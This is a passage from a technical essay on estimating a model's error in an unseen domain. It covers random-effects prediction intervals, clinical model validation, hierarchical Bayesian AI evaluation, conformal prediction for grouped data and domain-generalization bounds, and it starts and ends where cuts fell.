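An error rate of −3.1% is impossible. The interval goes below zero because a normal curve is symmetric, while the ten error rates cluster at the low end, with one far above the rest. To avoid this, analysts usually replace each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any real value. *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea*, a review of how common breathlessness is, used log-odds because most of its proportions were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Analysts also apply this transformation to the AUC, which has fixed limits too.

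On this scale an error rate of 2% becomes −3.89, 6% becomes −2.75 and 16% becomes −1.66. The noise variance for a domain with x errors in m items is approximately 1/x + 1/(m − x). The other steps are the same.

| Step | In percentage points | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ten domains | 6.0 | −2.92 |
| Variance of the observed values | 16.7 | 0.414 |
| Average noise variance | 2.8 | 0.120 |
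| τ | 3.7 | 0.54 |
| Standard error of the average | 1.29 | 0.20 |
| 95% prediction interval | −3.1 to 15.1 | −4.26 to −1.59 |
| The same interval as error rates | −3.1% to 15.1% | 1.4% to 17.0% |

The new interval stays above zero and extends further upwards, which matters more to a user worried about a bad result. Weighting the domains by their precision moves it slightly, to about 1.5% to 18.5%. The unweighted interval's centre converts back to 5.1%, the error rate of the median domain. The mean over domains is higher, about 5.8%, because the distribution is skewed. The same fit gives the eleventh domain about a 12% chance of exceeding a 10% limit, compared with 17% from the calculation in percentage points.

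The review of breathlessness used a shortcut, the average plus or minus 2τ, which treats both the average and τ as known. In the example, it would give a range of 1.8% to 13.7%, which excludes the observed rate of the worst studied domain.

### Rare, very bad domains

Switching to log-odds removes the impossible values and makes domain 10 look less extreme, at 2.0 standard deviations above the average instead of 2.4. But the analyst still assumes a normal curve, now for the log-odds, and ten domains are too few to check whether its upper tail is right.

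Suppose that one domain in twenty has a fault, such as a wrongly configured scanner, that raises the error rate to 40%. Testers who pick ten domains at random have a 60% chance of picking no faulty ones, in which case they would fit the curve to ordinary domains only. Even the fit above, which includes one fairly bad domain, gives an error rate of 40% or more a probability of only about 0.1%, while the true probability would be 5%.

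The 95% interval might still have nearly the right coverage, since it leaves out 5% of domains by design, but those domains could be much worse than its upper end. A user who could not tolerate a 40% error rate needs evidence about how such faults arise, which a wider multiplier doesn't provide. Methods that assume only that domains are exchangeable don't need the curve, but they also can't reveal a fault that was absent from every studied domain.

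### Two clinical models

*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016) shows how much the choice of interval can matter. Its first example is a model that estimates the probability that a patient has deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. The model's developers tested it in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. The measure was E/O, the number of cases expected from the model's predictions divided by the number observed. The ideal value is 1, and a lower value means the model predicts too few cases.

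The ratio averaged 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32, which Riley and colleagues call excellent calibration on average. The 95% prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72. At the ends of this interval, the model would predict 38 or 272 cases for every 100 that occur. On a logarithmic scale, where half and double are equally far from 1, the prediction interval is nearly four times as wide as the confidence interval for the mean. The model also often distinguished patients with a clot from those without only moderately well, and Riley and colleagues considered the model inadequate without recalibration or additional predictors.

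The second example is QRISK2, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its performance was measured with the C statistic, which works like the AUC and reaches 1 when the model ranks patients perfectly. Over 364 general practices it averaged 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.826 to 0.833. The prediction interval for a new practice ran from 0.76 to 0.88, about 17 times as wide. Hundreds of practices had determined the mean almost exactly, so nearly all of the prediction interval's width came from τ.

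A model can be usable even if the gap between the two intervals is wide. A C statistic of 0.76 is still fairly good, so QRISK2 probably ranks patients acceptably in most new practices. But with an E/O of 0.38, doctors could fail to investigate many patients who have a clot.

Researchers often report I² instead of a prediction interval. I² is the share of the observed variation that comes from real differences rather than sampling noise. It was 97% for the thrombosis model's E/O, 81% for QRISK2's C statistic and 83% in the invented example. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out that I² is only a proportion, so it doesn't show how widely the true values vary. If every study were very large, I² would be close to 100% even if the real differences were too small to matter.

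Users can sometimes narrow the range if they know something about the new domain. Riley and colleagues found that QRISK2's C statistic was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers. A regression on such features leaves a smaller unexplained spread, and this τ would be the relevant one for a practice whose age profile is known. Adjusting the model can narrow the range even more. For Snell and colleagues' breast cancer model, re-estimating each country's baseline mortality narrowed the prediction interval for the calibration slope from 0.41–1.58 to 0.93–1.08, but this adjustment requires mortality data from the new country.

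### Where the per-domain errors come from

All these calculations use one error rate per domain, and each rate must come from a domain that was not used to train the model. If the model is already finished, as QRISK2 was, testers can apply it in other domains. If the developers want to train on every domain they have, they need a held-out-domain test, which leaves a different domain out of training in each round and tests the model on it. They record a standard error with each of the k results and combine the results in a random-effects model to get a mean, τ and a prediction interval.

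The developers then fit the final model on all k domains. No round tests this model, since each tests a slightly different one trained on one domain fewer. The k results are also not quite independent, because the rounds share most of their training data.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, prefer this procedure to a single random split of the patients, which leaves less data for training and draws the test patients from the same source as the training patients. For very large datasets with hundreds of clusters, Riley and colleagues suggest holding out 20 or more, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of settings. This is a good way to find out where a model fails, but deliberately varied domains are not a random sample, so their τ may overstate the spread among ordinary domains.

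A model's results at a new hospital can differ greatly from those of a test within the same hospitals, as a recent Chinese study shows. In *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy in maintenance hemodialysis*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used data from 328 patients at four centres to build a model that identifies dialysis patients whose actual medication differs from what their doctors prescribed. The AUC was 0.723 on the patients used for fitting, and 0.701 after a correction for overfitting that resampled patients. When they held out one centre at a time, the pooled AUC was 0.601, and the AUC at individual centres ranged from 0.462 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.789.

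Some of that range is noise, though probably not all of it. Only 72 patients had no discrepancy, about 18 per centre, so the standard error of each centre's AUC is roughly 0.07. With four centres, the multiplier for a formal prediction interval is 4.3, so the interval would cover most of the scale from 0 to 1. The 0.601 may also be slightly too high, because the researchers had used data from all four centres to choose the predictors. To avoid this, developers have to repeat the selection of predictors in every round of the test.

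The drop isn't always large. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* held out each of four hospitals in turn, with 1,782 patients in all, and the AUC fell only from 0.769 to 0.753. The second figure was calculated from the combined predictions of all four rounds, so on its own it gives no range for a fifth hospital. *Developing and validating the CE-MACE model*, which concerns serious heart problems in the year after a flare-up of chronic lung disease, combined the results from its held-out regions with a random-effects model. This gave a C statistic of 0.752, with an interval from 0.746 to 0.759, but the interval is for the average region and may be much too narrow for a new one.

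### Partial pooling

A random-effects model can also improve the estimates for domains that testers have studied only briefly. Instead of taking each observed rate at face value, or replacing it with the overall average, the analyst takes a compromise between the two:

θ̂ᵢ = μ̂ + w(yᵢ − μ̂), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Statisticians call this partial pooling. With 200 items per domain, w is 0.83, and the estimate for domain 10 moves from 16% to 14.3%. With 20 items per domain, w falls to 0.33, so a domain with 3 errors out of 20 gets an estimate of 9% instead of 15%. If μ and τ are known, the typical error of an estimate from 20 items drops from 5.3 points to 3.0 without more testing.

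A new domain has no items, so its w is zero. Its estimate is μ̂, and τ remains as the uncertainty. Partial pooling helps with a new domain only by improving the estimates of μ and τ.

It also makes a truly bad studied domain look better than its own data suggest. The intervals around the adjusted estimates can also be too narrow. In simulations with normally distributed data, *Study specific prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* found that 95% intervals of this kind had the right coverage when the analyst knew τ, but too little when the analyst had to estimate τ and the studies really differed.

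### Hierarchical Bayesian models for AI evaluation

A Bayesian version assigns prior distributions to μ and τ, updates them with the data, and averages its predictions over all values of τ that remain plausible. Higgins and colleagues considered this the most natural way to include the full uncertainty in a prediction, but warned that the results can be sensitive to the priors. A Bayesian model can also handle small counts, because it can use them directly instead of taking the log-odds of each observed error rate. A domain with a 6% error rate will show no errors in 20 items about 29% of the time, and the log-odds of zero is minus infinity.

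Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, brought this approach to AI testing at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their motive was partly cost, since a single task for an AI agent can use up hundreds of dollars' worth of computation, and they present the method as reliable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The simplest version, with τ for the spread between domains in log-odds, is

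correctⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)
logit(pⱼ) ~ Normal(μ, τ)

where nⱼ is the number of items in domain j and pⱼ is the model's true accuracy there.

They first applied the hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, using 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Estimated accuracy was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. Pooling all the items would give about 78%, because most are reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance was midway between the two domains. In a second comparison, of two language models on four benchmarks, its results supported the same differences on two of the benchmarks as conventional t-tests had. Partial pooling could improve little because each benchmark had hundreds or thousands of items.

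The third case was closer to the intended use. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a test for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than a binomial one. A 2026 follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared the hierarchical model with simple confidence intervals, resampling items and resampling whole clusters. The two methods that ignored grouping gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between models. Resampling whole clusters accounted for grouping, but its estimates shifted with the amount of data. The hierarchical model's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

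This is good evidence of stability, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. A tight prior also stabilises an estimate, by preventing the data from moving it far. The comparison also concerned the effect of reasoning, so it provides little evidence about how well the method predicts performance in a new domain.

In the first HiBayES example, the prior on τ is too narrow for the data. Luettgau and colleagues used a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below about 0.2. The two domains' accuracies, 47% and 84%, are 1.78 apart in log-odds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.26. With thousands of items, the prior hardly affects the estimates for the two domains, but it strongly affects the estimate of τ, because only two domains provide information about it.

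A rough calculation with the published priors and results puts the most probable τ at about 0.35. A 95% range for accuracy in a third domain would then be about 48% to 83%, which is no wider than the gap between the two domains already tested. If the scale of the prior were 1 instead of 0.1, the most probable τ would be about 0.9 and the range would run from roughly 20% to over 90%. The classical formula gives no interval for two domains. The Bayesian model does give one, but most of its width comes from the prior. (Luettgau and colleagues used the model to estimate performance in the two tested domains, for which the prior does little harm.)

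*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), also from the institute, describes software that ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. Its default prior for the spread between the items of a task has a mean of 1 in log-odds. In nine trials, the software would have cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% with little change in the scores. But a precise estimate for a tested task does not guarantee a precise prediction for an untested one. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar model to stabilize the results of tasks with few questions, and notes that prior knowledge of a model's performance can be hard to express as a distribution.

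The most defensible prior for τ is probably one based on the spread that earlier models showed across many domains of the same kind, much as Qiu widened intervals with a ρ estimated from other data. Luettgau and colleagues similarly propose storing what is learned about a model's capabilities from each evaluation and using it as the prior for the next. Until such records exist, an analyst with only a few domains can run the calculation with a tight prior and again with a loose one, and report both ranges.

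## Intervals that assume only interchangeable domains

If the eleven domains are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest error. Testers can then rank the results to set an upper limit on the new domain's error, without assuming the normal distribution of the random-effects model.

### The worst studied domain as an upper limit

Suppose the developers finished the model before anyone tried it in the ten domains, and the testers will also try it on 200 items in the eleventh. If they rank all eleven observed error rates, the eleventh domain is equally likely to take any place. It has the highest rate with probability 1/11, or less if domains can tie. The worst of the ten studied domains had an error rate of 16%, so 16% is an upper limit for the eleventh domain's observed rate with 10/11 (about 91%) confidence.

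By the same reasoning, the second-highest studied rate, 9%, is an upper limit at 82% confidence, because the eleventh domain's error rate exceeds it only if that domain is one of the two worst of the eleven. The range from 2% to 16% also has 82% confidence, because the eleventh domain's rate falls outside it only if that domain is the best or the worst.

With k studied domains, the highest confidence available is k/(k + 1). Reaching 95% therefore takes 19 domains, and reaching 99% takes 99, however many items each domain holds. With fewer than 19, the only 95% upper limit that ranking supports is an error rate of 100%.

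For comparison, the random-effects calculation in log-odds gives a 91% limit of about 13% for the observed rate, so the limit here is about three points higher without the assumption of a normal curve. Dropping that assumption also makes the limit depend on a single domain. If domain 10 had produced 80 errors instead of 32, the limit would be 40%, however low the error rates in the other nine domains were.

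The limit applies to the error rate that testers would observe in a sample of the same size, which can differ from the true rate. If every domain had a true error rate of 1% and the testers tried only ten items in each, they would see no errors in any domain about 37% of the time. Their upper limit would then be 0%, which is below the true rate.

The 91% is an average over all the collections of domains that the testers might have drawn, as is the coverage of a random-effects interval. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that the probability in guarantees of this type covers everything random, which here includes the draw of the studied domains. For the ten domains the testers actually have, the share of the population with a higher error rate than the worst of them could be well above 9%. If domains are independent draws, there is a 5% chance that this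 share is more than a quarter.

### Training on some domains and testing on others

Ranking fails for a model trained on the ten domains, because the model has adapted to them and not to the eleventh. Andrews and colleagues avoid this problem with a four-step procedure that uses only errors from domains outside the training set.

1. Choose r of the k studied domains and train the model on them.
2. Measure its error in each of the other k − r domains.
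3. Repeat this for every possible choice of r training domains, and pool all the errors.
4. Take the q-quantile of the pooled errors as the upper limit and the (1 − q)-quantile as the lower limit. With q = 0.95, these are the 95th and 5th percentiles.

The quantity to predict is the error in the new domain of a model trained on r randomly chosen studied domains. If all the domains are exchangeable, this error lies between the two limits with a probability of at least

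2q(k − r)/(k + 1) − 1

and it lies at or below the upper limit with a probability of at least q(k − r)/(k + 1).

The proof works by counting and is easiest to follow with r = 1. In that case, the errors form a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain, and the new domain has both a row and a column. The diagonal is blank because no model is tested on its own training domain, so the table has (k + 1)k entries. The testers have seen only k(k − 1) of them because they have no data from the new domain. Under exchangeability, the error they want to predict is equally likely to be any entry in the full table.

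At least qk(k − 1) of the observed entries are at or below the upper limit. At worst, all the unobserved entries are above it. A random entry from the full table is therefore at or below the limit with probability at least qk(k − 1)/[(k + 1)k], which simplifies to q(k − 1)/(k + 1).

The testers' limit depends on which domain is new, but it is never below a fixed value, the entry at rank qk(k − 1), rounded up, in the full table. This is because leaving out a domain only deletes entries, so the entry at the same rank among those that remain is at least as high. The count therefore still holds, whichever domain is new. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, and subtracting both chances of failure from 1 gives the two-sided formula.

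With k = 44, r = 1 and q = 0.95, the guarantee is 0.95 × 43/45 = 0.908 for the upper limit alone and 2 × 0.908 − 1 = 0.816 for the range, which Andrews and colleagues give as 81%. They prove that the guarantee is not far from the actual coverage. Here the actual coverage is at most about 91% if no two errors are equal.

The table below gives the guaranteed confidence when the limits are the best and worst errors observed (q = 1).

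| Studied domains | Upper limit only, fixed model | Range, fixed model | Range, model trained on one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 64% |
| 19 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 44 | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 99 | 99% | 98% | 96% |

Training on more domains may give a better model, but it weakens the guarantee. With three training domains out of 44 and q = 0.95, the guarantee falls from 81% to 73%. In a held-out-domain test, r = k − 1, so the guarantee for the upper limit is only q/(k + 1), or at most 9% for ten domains. The actual coverage is probably much higher, because leaving out one domain rarely changes the model much, but the counting proof doesn't show this.

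### How people value lotteries

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to their 44 groups of experimental subjects. The subjects had stated their certainty equivalents for various lotteries, meaning the sure amount of money they considered as good as each lottery. One method for predicting these amounts was cumulative prospect theory, an economic model of how people weigh probabilities, gains and losses. Another was a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

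When the researchers trained and tested the models within the same group, the random forest had a lower error than the economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the error of prospect theory was only 6% higher on average.

The order changed when they trained on one group and tested on another. They divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted to the test group itself, so a value of 1 means the transfer added no error. The 81% range for this normalised error was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The forest still had the lower error in about 35% of the pairs of groups, but in some of the others its error was much higher.

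The difference came mainly from which lotteries the groups had seen. In the study that supplied 30 of the groups, 29 groups valued the same 27 lotteries and the other valued 23 of them. Among these groups, the methods gave indistinguishable ranges for the unnormalised error, and their normalised ranges were closer than before.

An example from the paper shows why new lotteries are a problem. Suppose the only training case is an even chance of $10 or nothing, which people value at $3. A decision tree fitted to this case predicts $3 for every lottery. If the next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, the tree still predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10. A standard economic model fitted to the same case predicts about $10.80, close to the $11 at which people in the example value the lottery.

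In these data, raising q from 0.95 to 1 increases the guarantee from 81% to 91%, but the upper limit then depends on the single worst pair of groups. For prospect theory, the limit on the normalised error rises from 2.62 to 6.01, and the limit on the raw error rises from about $16 to about $28,000. A limit of $28,000 is too high to help someone plan an experiment with small prizes.

Nearly half of the group pairs came from the 30-group study alone, so the ranges may be too narrow for a group from a new paper. Andrews and colleagues also treated each of the 14 papers as one domain, and the machine-learning methods again transferred worse than the economic models. With k = 14, however, the guaranteed coverage was only 65%.

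### When the new domain comes from another population

Studied domains are rarely a random draw from the population a user cares about, so Andrews and colleagues also allow the new domain to come from a different population. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common a given kind of domain is in the new population than in the studied one. If the analyst knows this ratio, they can weight each pooled error by the ratio for its test domain.

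Analysts seldom know the ratio, but they may be willing to assume that it always lies between 1/Γ and Γ. With Γ = 2, for example, no kind of domain is more than twice as common in the new population, or less than half as common. The guarantee for the range becomes

2q(k − r)/(k + Γ²) − 1

For the 44 groups, it falls from 82% at Γ = 1 to 70% at Γ = 2, 54% at Γ = 3 and 18% at Γ = 5.

The limits also get worse. The formula applies to quantiles of the weighted errors, so an analyst who doesn't know the weights has to use the highest upper limit that any permitted weights would give.

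In the ten-domain example, 9% was an upper limit at 82% confidence. With Γ = 2, domain 10 could have four times the weight of each other domain, or 4/13 of the total. The domains with errors of 9% or less might then have only 69% of the weight, and the guaranteed confidence in the 9% limit drops to 0.69 × 10/14, or about 49%. An analyst who wants more confidence has to use 16%, which is the highest error observed and so the highest limit available. The guaranteed confidence in that limit also falls, from 91% to 71%.

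The analyst can't determine Γ from results in the studied domains. No finite Γ allows for a kind of domain that never occurs in the studied population, such as hospitals with a new type of scanner. Comparisons between models can be less sensitive to the value of Γ. For every Γ, prospect theory's worst-case upper limit was no higher than the random forest's at the median and all higher quantiles.

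### Ranges for individual cases

Conformal prediction uses the same kind of argument to attach a range to each individual prediction. For example, if a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for six days, the conformal range might be three to nine days. In the simplest version, the analyst holds back some labelled cases from training and measures how far off the model is on each. The analyst then adds one imaginary case with an infinite error to stand for the new patient, and makes the range wide enough to cover the desired share of all these errors.

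This method requires exchangeable cases, and patients from several hospitals aren't exchangeable if those from the same hospital resemble one another. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, adapted the method to exchangeable groups. If the analyst holds back k domains from training, each gets a total weight of 1/(k + 1), shared equally among its cases. An imaginary domain with infinite errors gets the remaining 1/(k + 1). A nominal 1 − α range then contains the answer for one case from a new domain with probability at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 2/(k + 1) if no errors are tied.

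The ranking argument's limits on confidence also apply here. With ten held-back domains, the imaginary domain has a weight of 1/11, which is more than 5%, so a 95% range is infinitely wide. This happened in a simulation by Mallick and colleagues, who had 20 domains but needed ten of them to train the model. A 90% range was finite, but to produce it the method had to cover 99% of the observed errors.

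### Average coverage and coverage in most domains

Coverage can average 90% even when it differs greatly between domains. The ranges could be right for 90% of patients in every hospital, or right for all patients in nine hospitals out of ten and for none in the tenth.

Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, therefore study the guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the ranges cover at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases in the new domain. If α is 0.05 and δ is 0.1, there must be at least a 90% chance that the ranges cover at least 95% of the patients in a new hospital. Average coverage has to be very high to imply anything similar, since even an average of 99% guarantees only that no more than one hospital in five has coverage below 95%.

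One of their methods trains the model on some domains and holds back the rest. For each held-back domain, it finds the interval width that would have covered 95% of the cases there. The analyst can then rank these widths like error rates. With ten held-back domains, the largest width is enough to cover 95% of the cases in a new domain with a probability of at least 10/11.

A second method makes better use of a small number of domains by leaving out each one in turn, as in a held-out-domain test. It finds the required width for each omitted domain and again takes a high quantile of these widths. The final range runs from the lowest prediction of the k models minus this quantile to the highest prediction plus this quantile. These ranges have a proven guarantee for new domains, even though each model trains on all domains but one. However, they are wider wherever the models disagree.

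Duchi and colleagues tested both methods on electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, on a scale from 0 to 2,000. They had 15 electrodes with roughly 20,000 measurements each, and repeatedly chose five at random to build the ranges and used the other ten to test them. Coverage was as high as promised, but for values of δ below about a third, the first method returned the whole scale as its range. The five electrodes supplied about 100,000 measurements, but after training, only two or three electrodes were left for setting the width.

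In a second test, the researchers used wildlife photographs from 219 cameras, 50 for building the prediction sets and 169 for testing them. Splitting the domains gave smaller sets than leaving out one at a time, whereas with five electrodes it had given wider ranges. An analyst with a handful of domains should therefore probably leave out one at a time, while one with dozens can split them.

Both kinds of guarantee hold on average over new domains, so neither applies to one particular hospital. Duchi and colleagues show that guaranteeing coverage in each individual domain is essentially impossible without assumptions about the distributions.

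Some methods with similar names solve different problems. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) aims for the promised coverage on new cases from each of several studied sources, but not on cases from other sources. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) gives approximate coverage in new domains, but only under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs differs between domains.

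### Using a few labelled cases from the new domain

A single unusual domain can make the ranges very wide everywhere, because the method must allow for a new domain that is just as unusual. A small sample from the new domain can show whether it is. Duchi and colleagues label 20 or 30 cases there, measure the size of the model's errors, and scale the width of the ranges accordingly. They do the same with equally small samples from the studied domains, so that all the domains remain exchangeable. This reduced the average size of the ranges in both datasets and kept the promised coverage, although it helped little with the electrodes when the required coverage within a domain was close to 100%.

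Mallick and colleagues also use the local cases to adjust the predictions. The new domain has only the few cases collected before someone needed a prediction, while the studied domains have their full numbers, so the domains are no longer exchangeable. The method therefore picks a studied domain at random, removes it from the calibration data, and treats the new domain as if it will eventually have as many cases as the removed one. It uses half of the local cases to adjust the predictions and adds the other half to the calibration data. It treats the errors on the cases still to come as infinite.

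The researchers tested this on census data by predicting the incomes of recent immigrants who worked full-time in 212 areas of California. Each trial used 20 areas as studied domains and one as the new domain, with a nominal coverage of 90%.

| Method | Labelled cases from the new area | Average width of range | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Not used | $531,000 | 98% |
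| Mallick and colleagues | 5 | $316,000 | 97% |
| Mallick and colleagues | 10 | $248,000 | 96% |
| Mallick and colleagues | 20 | $175,000 | 94% |

With 20 local cases, the ranges were 67% narrower than with none. Ordinary conformal prediction on the same 20 cases alone gave ranges averaging $211,000 wide, and with 15 or fewer cases its ranges were infinite. Even a $175,000 range is too wide to be much use for predicting one person's income, but the comparison suggests that a few local labels can narrow the ranges a lot when there are only 20 studied domains.

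Most of the benefit of local cases may come from using them to adjust the predictions. In a simulation with large differences between groups, 20 local cases reduced the interval width by 60%, but by only 22% when the method used them for calibration alone.

The guarantee also requires the number of cases in a domain to be independent of the domain's distribution. This is doubtful for hospitals, since large ones often receive the most difficult patients. Experiments by Mallick and colleagues suggest that moderate violations need not do much harm in practice, but the guarantee no longer applies.

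## What more domains and more test items each add

Testers with money for more testing can add new domains or try more items in the domains they already have. A finished model has a fixed error rate in each domain, and testers only have to measure it. Developers face the same choice when they collect training data, but their choice also changes the model.

### Measuring a finished model

With k domains and m items in each, the average observed error rate has variance

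τ²/k + σ²/(km)

where σ² is the variance of a single item's outcome within a domain. In the ten-domain example, σ² is about 550 squared percentage points and τ² is 13.9. That makes τ²/k equal to 1.39 and σ²/(km) equal to 0.28, and extra items in the same ten domains can only reduce the 0.28.

| Domains | Items per domain | Standard error of the mean | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 1.29 points | 340 |
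| 10 | Unlimited | 1.18 points | 405 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.98 points | 580 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.91 points | 680 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.64 points | 1,360 |

Spreading the original 2,000 items over 20 domains therefore helps more than testing unlimited items in ten.

Extra items do even less to narrow the prediction interval. Unlimited items in the ten domains would narrow it from ±9.1 points to ±9.0. Twenty domains with 100 items each would narrow it to ±8.1, mainly because the t multiplier would fall from 2.31 to 2.10. The added domains would also raise the confidence of a limit based on ranking from 91% to 95%.

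### How many items to test in each domain

New domains usually cost more than new items, since each hospital needs its own contract and data access. Suppose a domain costs C_d to open and each item costs C_i. A budget B then pays for k = B/(C_d + mC_i) domains, and the variance of the mean becomes

(τ² + σ²/m)(C_d + mC_i)/B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two parts that depend on m. One is τ²C_i·m, which grows with m, and the other is σ²C_d/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

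m = √[(C_d/C_i) × (σ²/τ²)]

In the example, σ²/τ² is about 40. If adding a domain costs as much as 100 items, not counting the domain's own items, it is best to use about 63 items per domain. The original test, with 200 items in each of ten domains, would cost as much as 3,000 items. The same budget would cover 18 domains with 63 items each and cut the standard error from 1.29 points to 1.12.

The best number of items per domain doesn't depend on the budget, so testers with more money should add more domains of the same size. They also don't need to know τ precisely, because with half or twice the best number of items, the standard error would still be only 1.17 points. If opening a domain cost as much as 1,000 items, which may well be true of some hospitals, testing 200 items per domain would be best.

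Testers can also calculate σ²/τ² from an intraclass correlation ρ measured in earlier tests, since the ratio equals (1 − ρ)/ρ. Qiu's value of ρ for the templates in GSM-Symbolic was 0.74. At that value, about two variants per template would be enough, even if writing a new template took as much work as generating ten variants of an old one.

This split is best for estimating the mean, but other aims require a different one. To estimate τ, testers need more items per domain (roughly 110 in the example) because they have to separate real differences between domains from noise. To find rare, very bad domains, they need more domains with fewer items in each. In the earlier example of a fault that affects one domain in twenty and raises the error to 40%, a sample of ten domains had a 60% chance of missing every faulty domain. The same budget would cover 25 domains with 20 items each, which would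 lower that chance to 28%. Twenty items are usually enough to notice the fault, since a faulty domain would produce about eight errors, compared with about one in an ordinary domain.

### Training a model for new domains

Learning theorists study training with generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proved such a bound for domains drawn at random from a population. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every model in a given class satisfies

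E_new ≤ E_studied + 2R(km) + 2R(k) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2km)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2k))

E_new is the model's average error over the population of domains, and E_studied is its average error on the training items. R is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its models can fit random labels on a given number of data points. R is high for flexible classes. For simple linear models, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of points.

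The bound contains R(k) as well as R(km) because a model can overfit in two ways. It can memorise quirks of individual items, and it can rely on patterns that happen to hold in the k training domains. Adding more items per domain reduces only the terms that contain km.

The terms with k are usually larger by a factor of about √m, or 14 for 200 items per domain. For ten domains and 95% confidence, the square-root term for items is 0.10 and the one for domains is 1.40. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Reducing the domain term to 0.10 would take about 2,000 domains. The bound is loose because it must hold for any spread of errors between 0 and 1, whereas the variance formula for a finished model uses the actual τ. The bound shows how the gap shrinks as data grow, but it is too loose to give a realistic range.

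Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, restate a later bound whose only square-root term shrinks with the total number of items. In that form, the bound can't be right for a single fixed model. Such a model has zero complexity, so the bound would imply that, given unlimited items from one hospital, the average error over all hospitals is no higher than the error at that one. Wang and colleagues criticise the bound for not separating the effects of items and domains. Their own version has a separate term for domains, which depends partly on how similar the domains are in the model's internal representation.

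The bound by Li and colleagues implies that developers who care about new domains should prefer simpler models and choose how simple a model to use by testing on held-out domains. In experiments on DomainBed, a standard benchmark for this problem, choosing this way worked better than choosing with held-out items from the training domains.

The bound concerns the average domain. To limit the error in individual domains, Li and colleagues use an inequality that holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance. If the mean error is 6% and τ is 3.7 points, at least 90% of domains have an error below about 17%. When τ is unknown, they replace the variance with its largest possible value given the mean, and the limit rises to about 79%.

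### How many domains are enough

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, aim for a model whose error is below a threshold t in nearly every domain, rather than one with only a low average error.

Dwork and colleagues give an example in which a developer has to choose between two rules. One has an error of 30% in every domain, and the other has an error of 0% in half of the domains and 50% in the rest. Ordinary training on pooled data picks the second rule because its average error is 25%. Dwork and colleagues instead pick the rule whose worst error in any training domain is lowest. They assume nothing about how the domains are related except that some rule in the class has an error below t by a margin α in every domain.

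A simple count shows how many domains this can take. Suppose a rule fails, meaning that its error exceeds the threshold, in more than 5% of domains. The chance that it passes in all k training domains is less than 0.95ᵏ. For a single finished model, 59 domains bring this below 5%. A developer choosing among 1,000 rules needs 194 domains to be equally sure that no such rule has passed by luck, and one choosing among a million needs 328. (This assumes enough items to know each rule's error in each training domain almost exactly.)

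Most model classes contain infinitely many rules, but many of them pass and fail in the same domains, so one has to count the different patterns of passing and failing instead. Dwork and colleagues define the domain shattering dimension for this purpose. A class of rules shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some rule has an error below t − α in every domain of one group and above t in every domain of the other. The dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

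Suppose staff at two hospitals mark the scans of ill patients, and each hospital uses its own symbol. A rule may use either symbol, both, or neither. Let t be 10% and α be 5 points.

| Rule | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses both symbols | 2% | 2% |
| Uses A's symbol only | 2% | 30% |
| Uses B's symbol only | 30% | 2% |
| Uses neither | 30% | 30% |

Every combination of passing and failing occurs, so these rules shatter the two hospitals and the dimension is 2. A rule's success at A therefore doesn't show whether it will succeed at B. Without the rule that uses only A's symbol, every rule that works at A would also work at B, and the dimension would be 1. With d hospitals and d symbols, a class that can use any combination of symbols has dimension d.

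Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their method fails in a share of new domains of at most about

(d log²k + log(1/δ))/k

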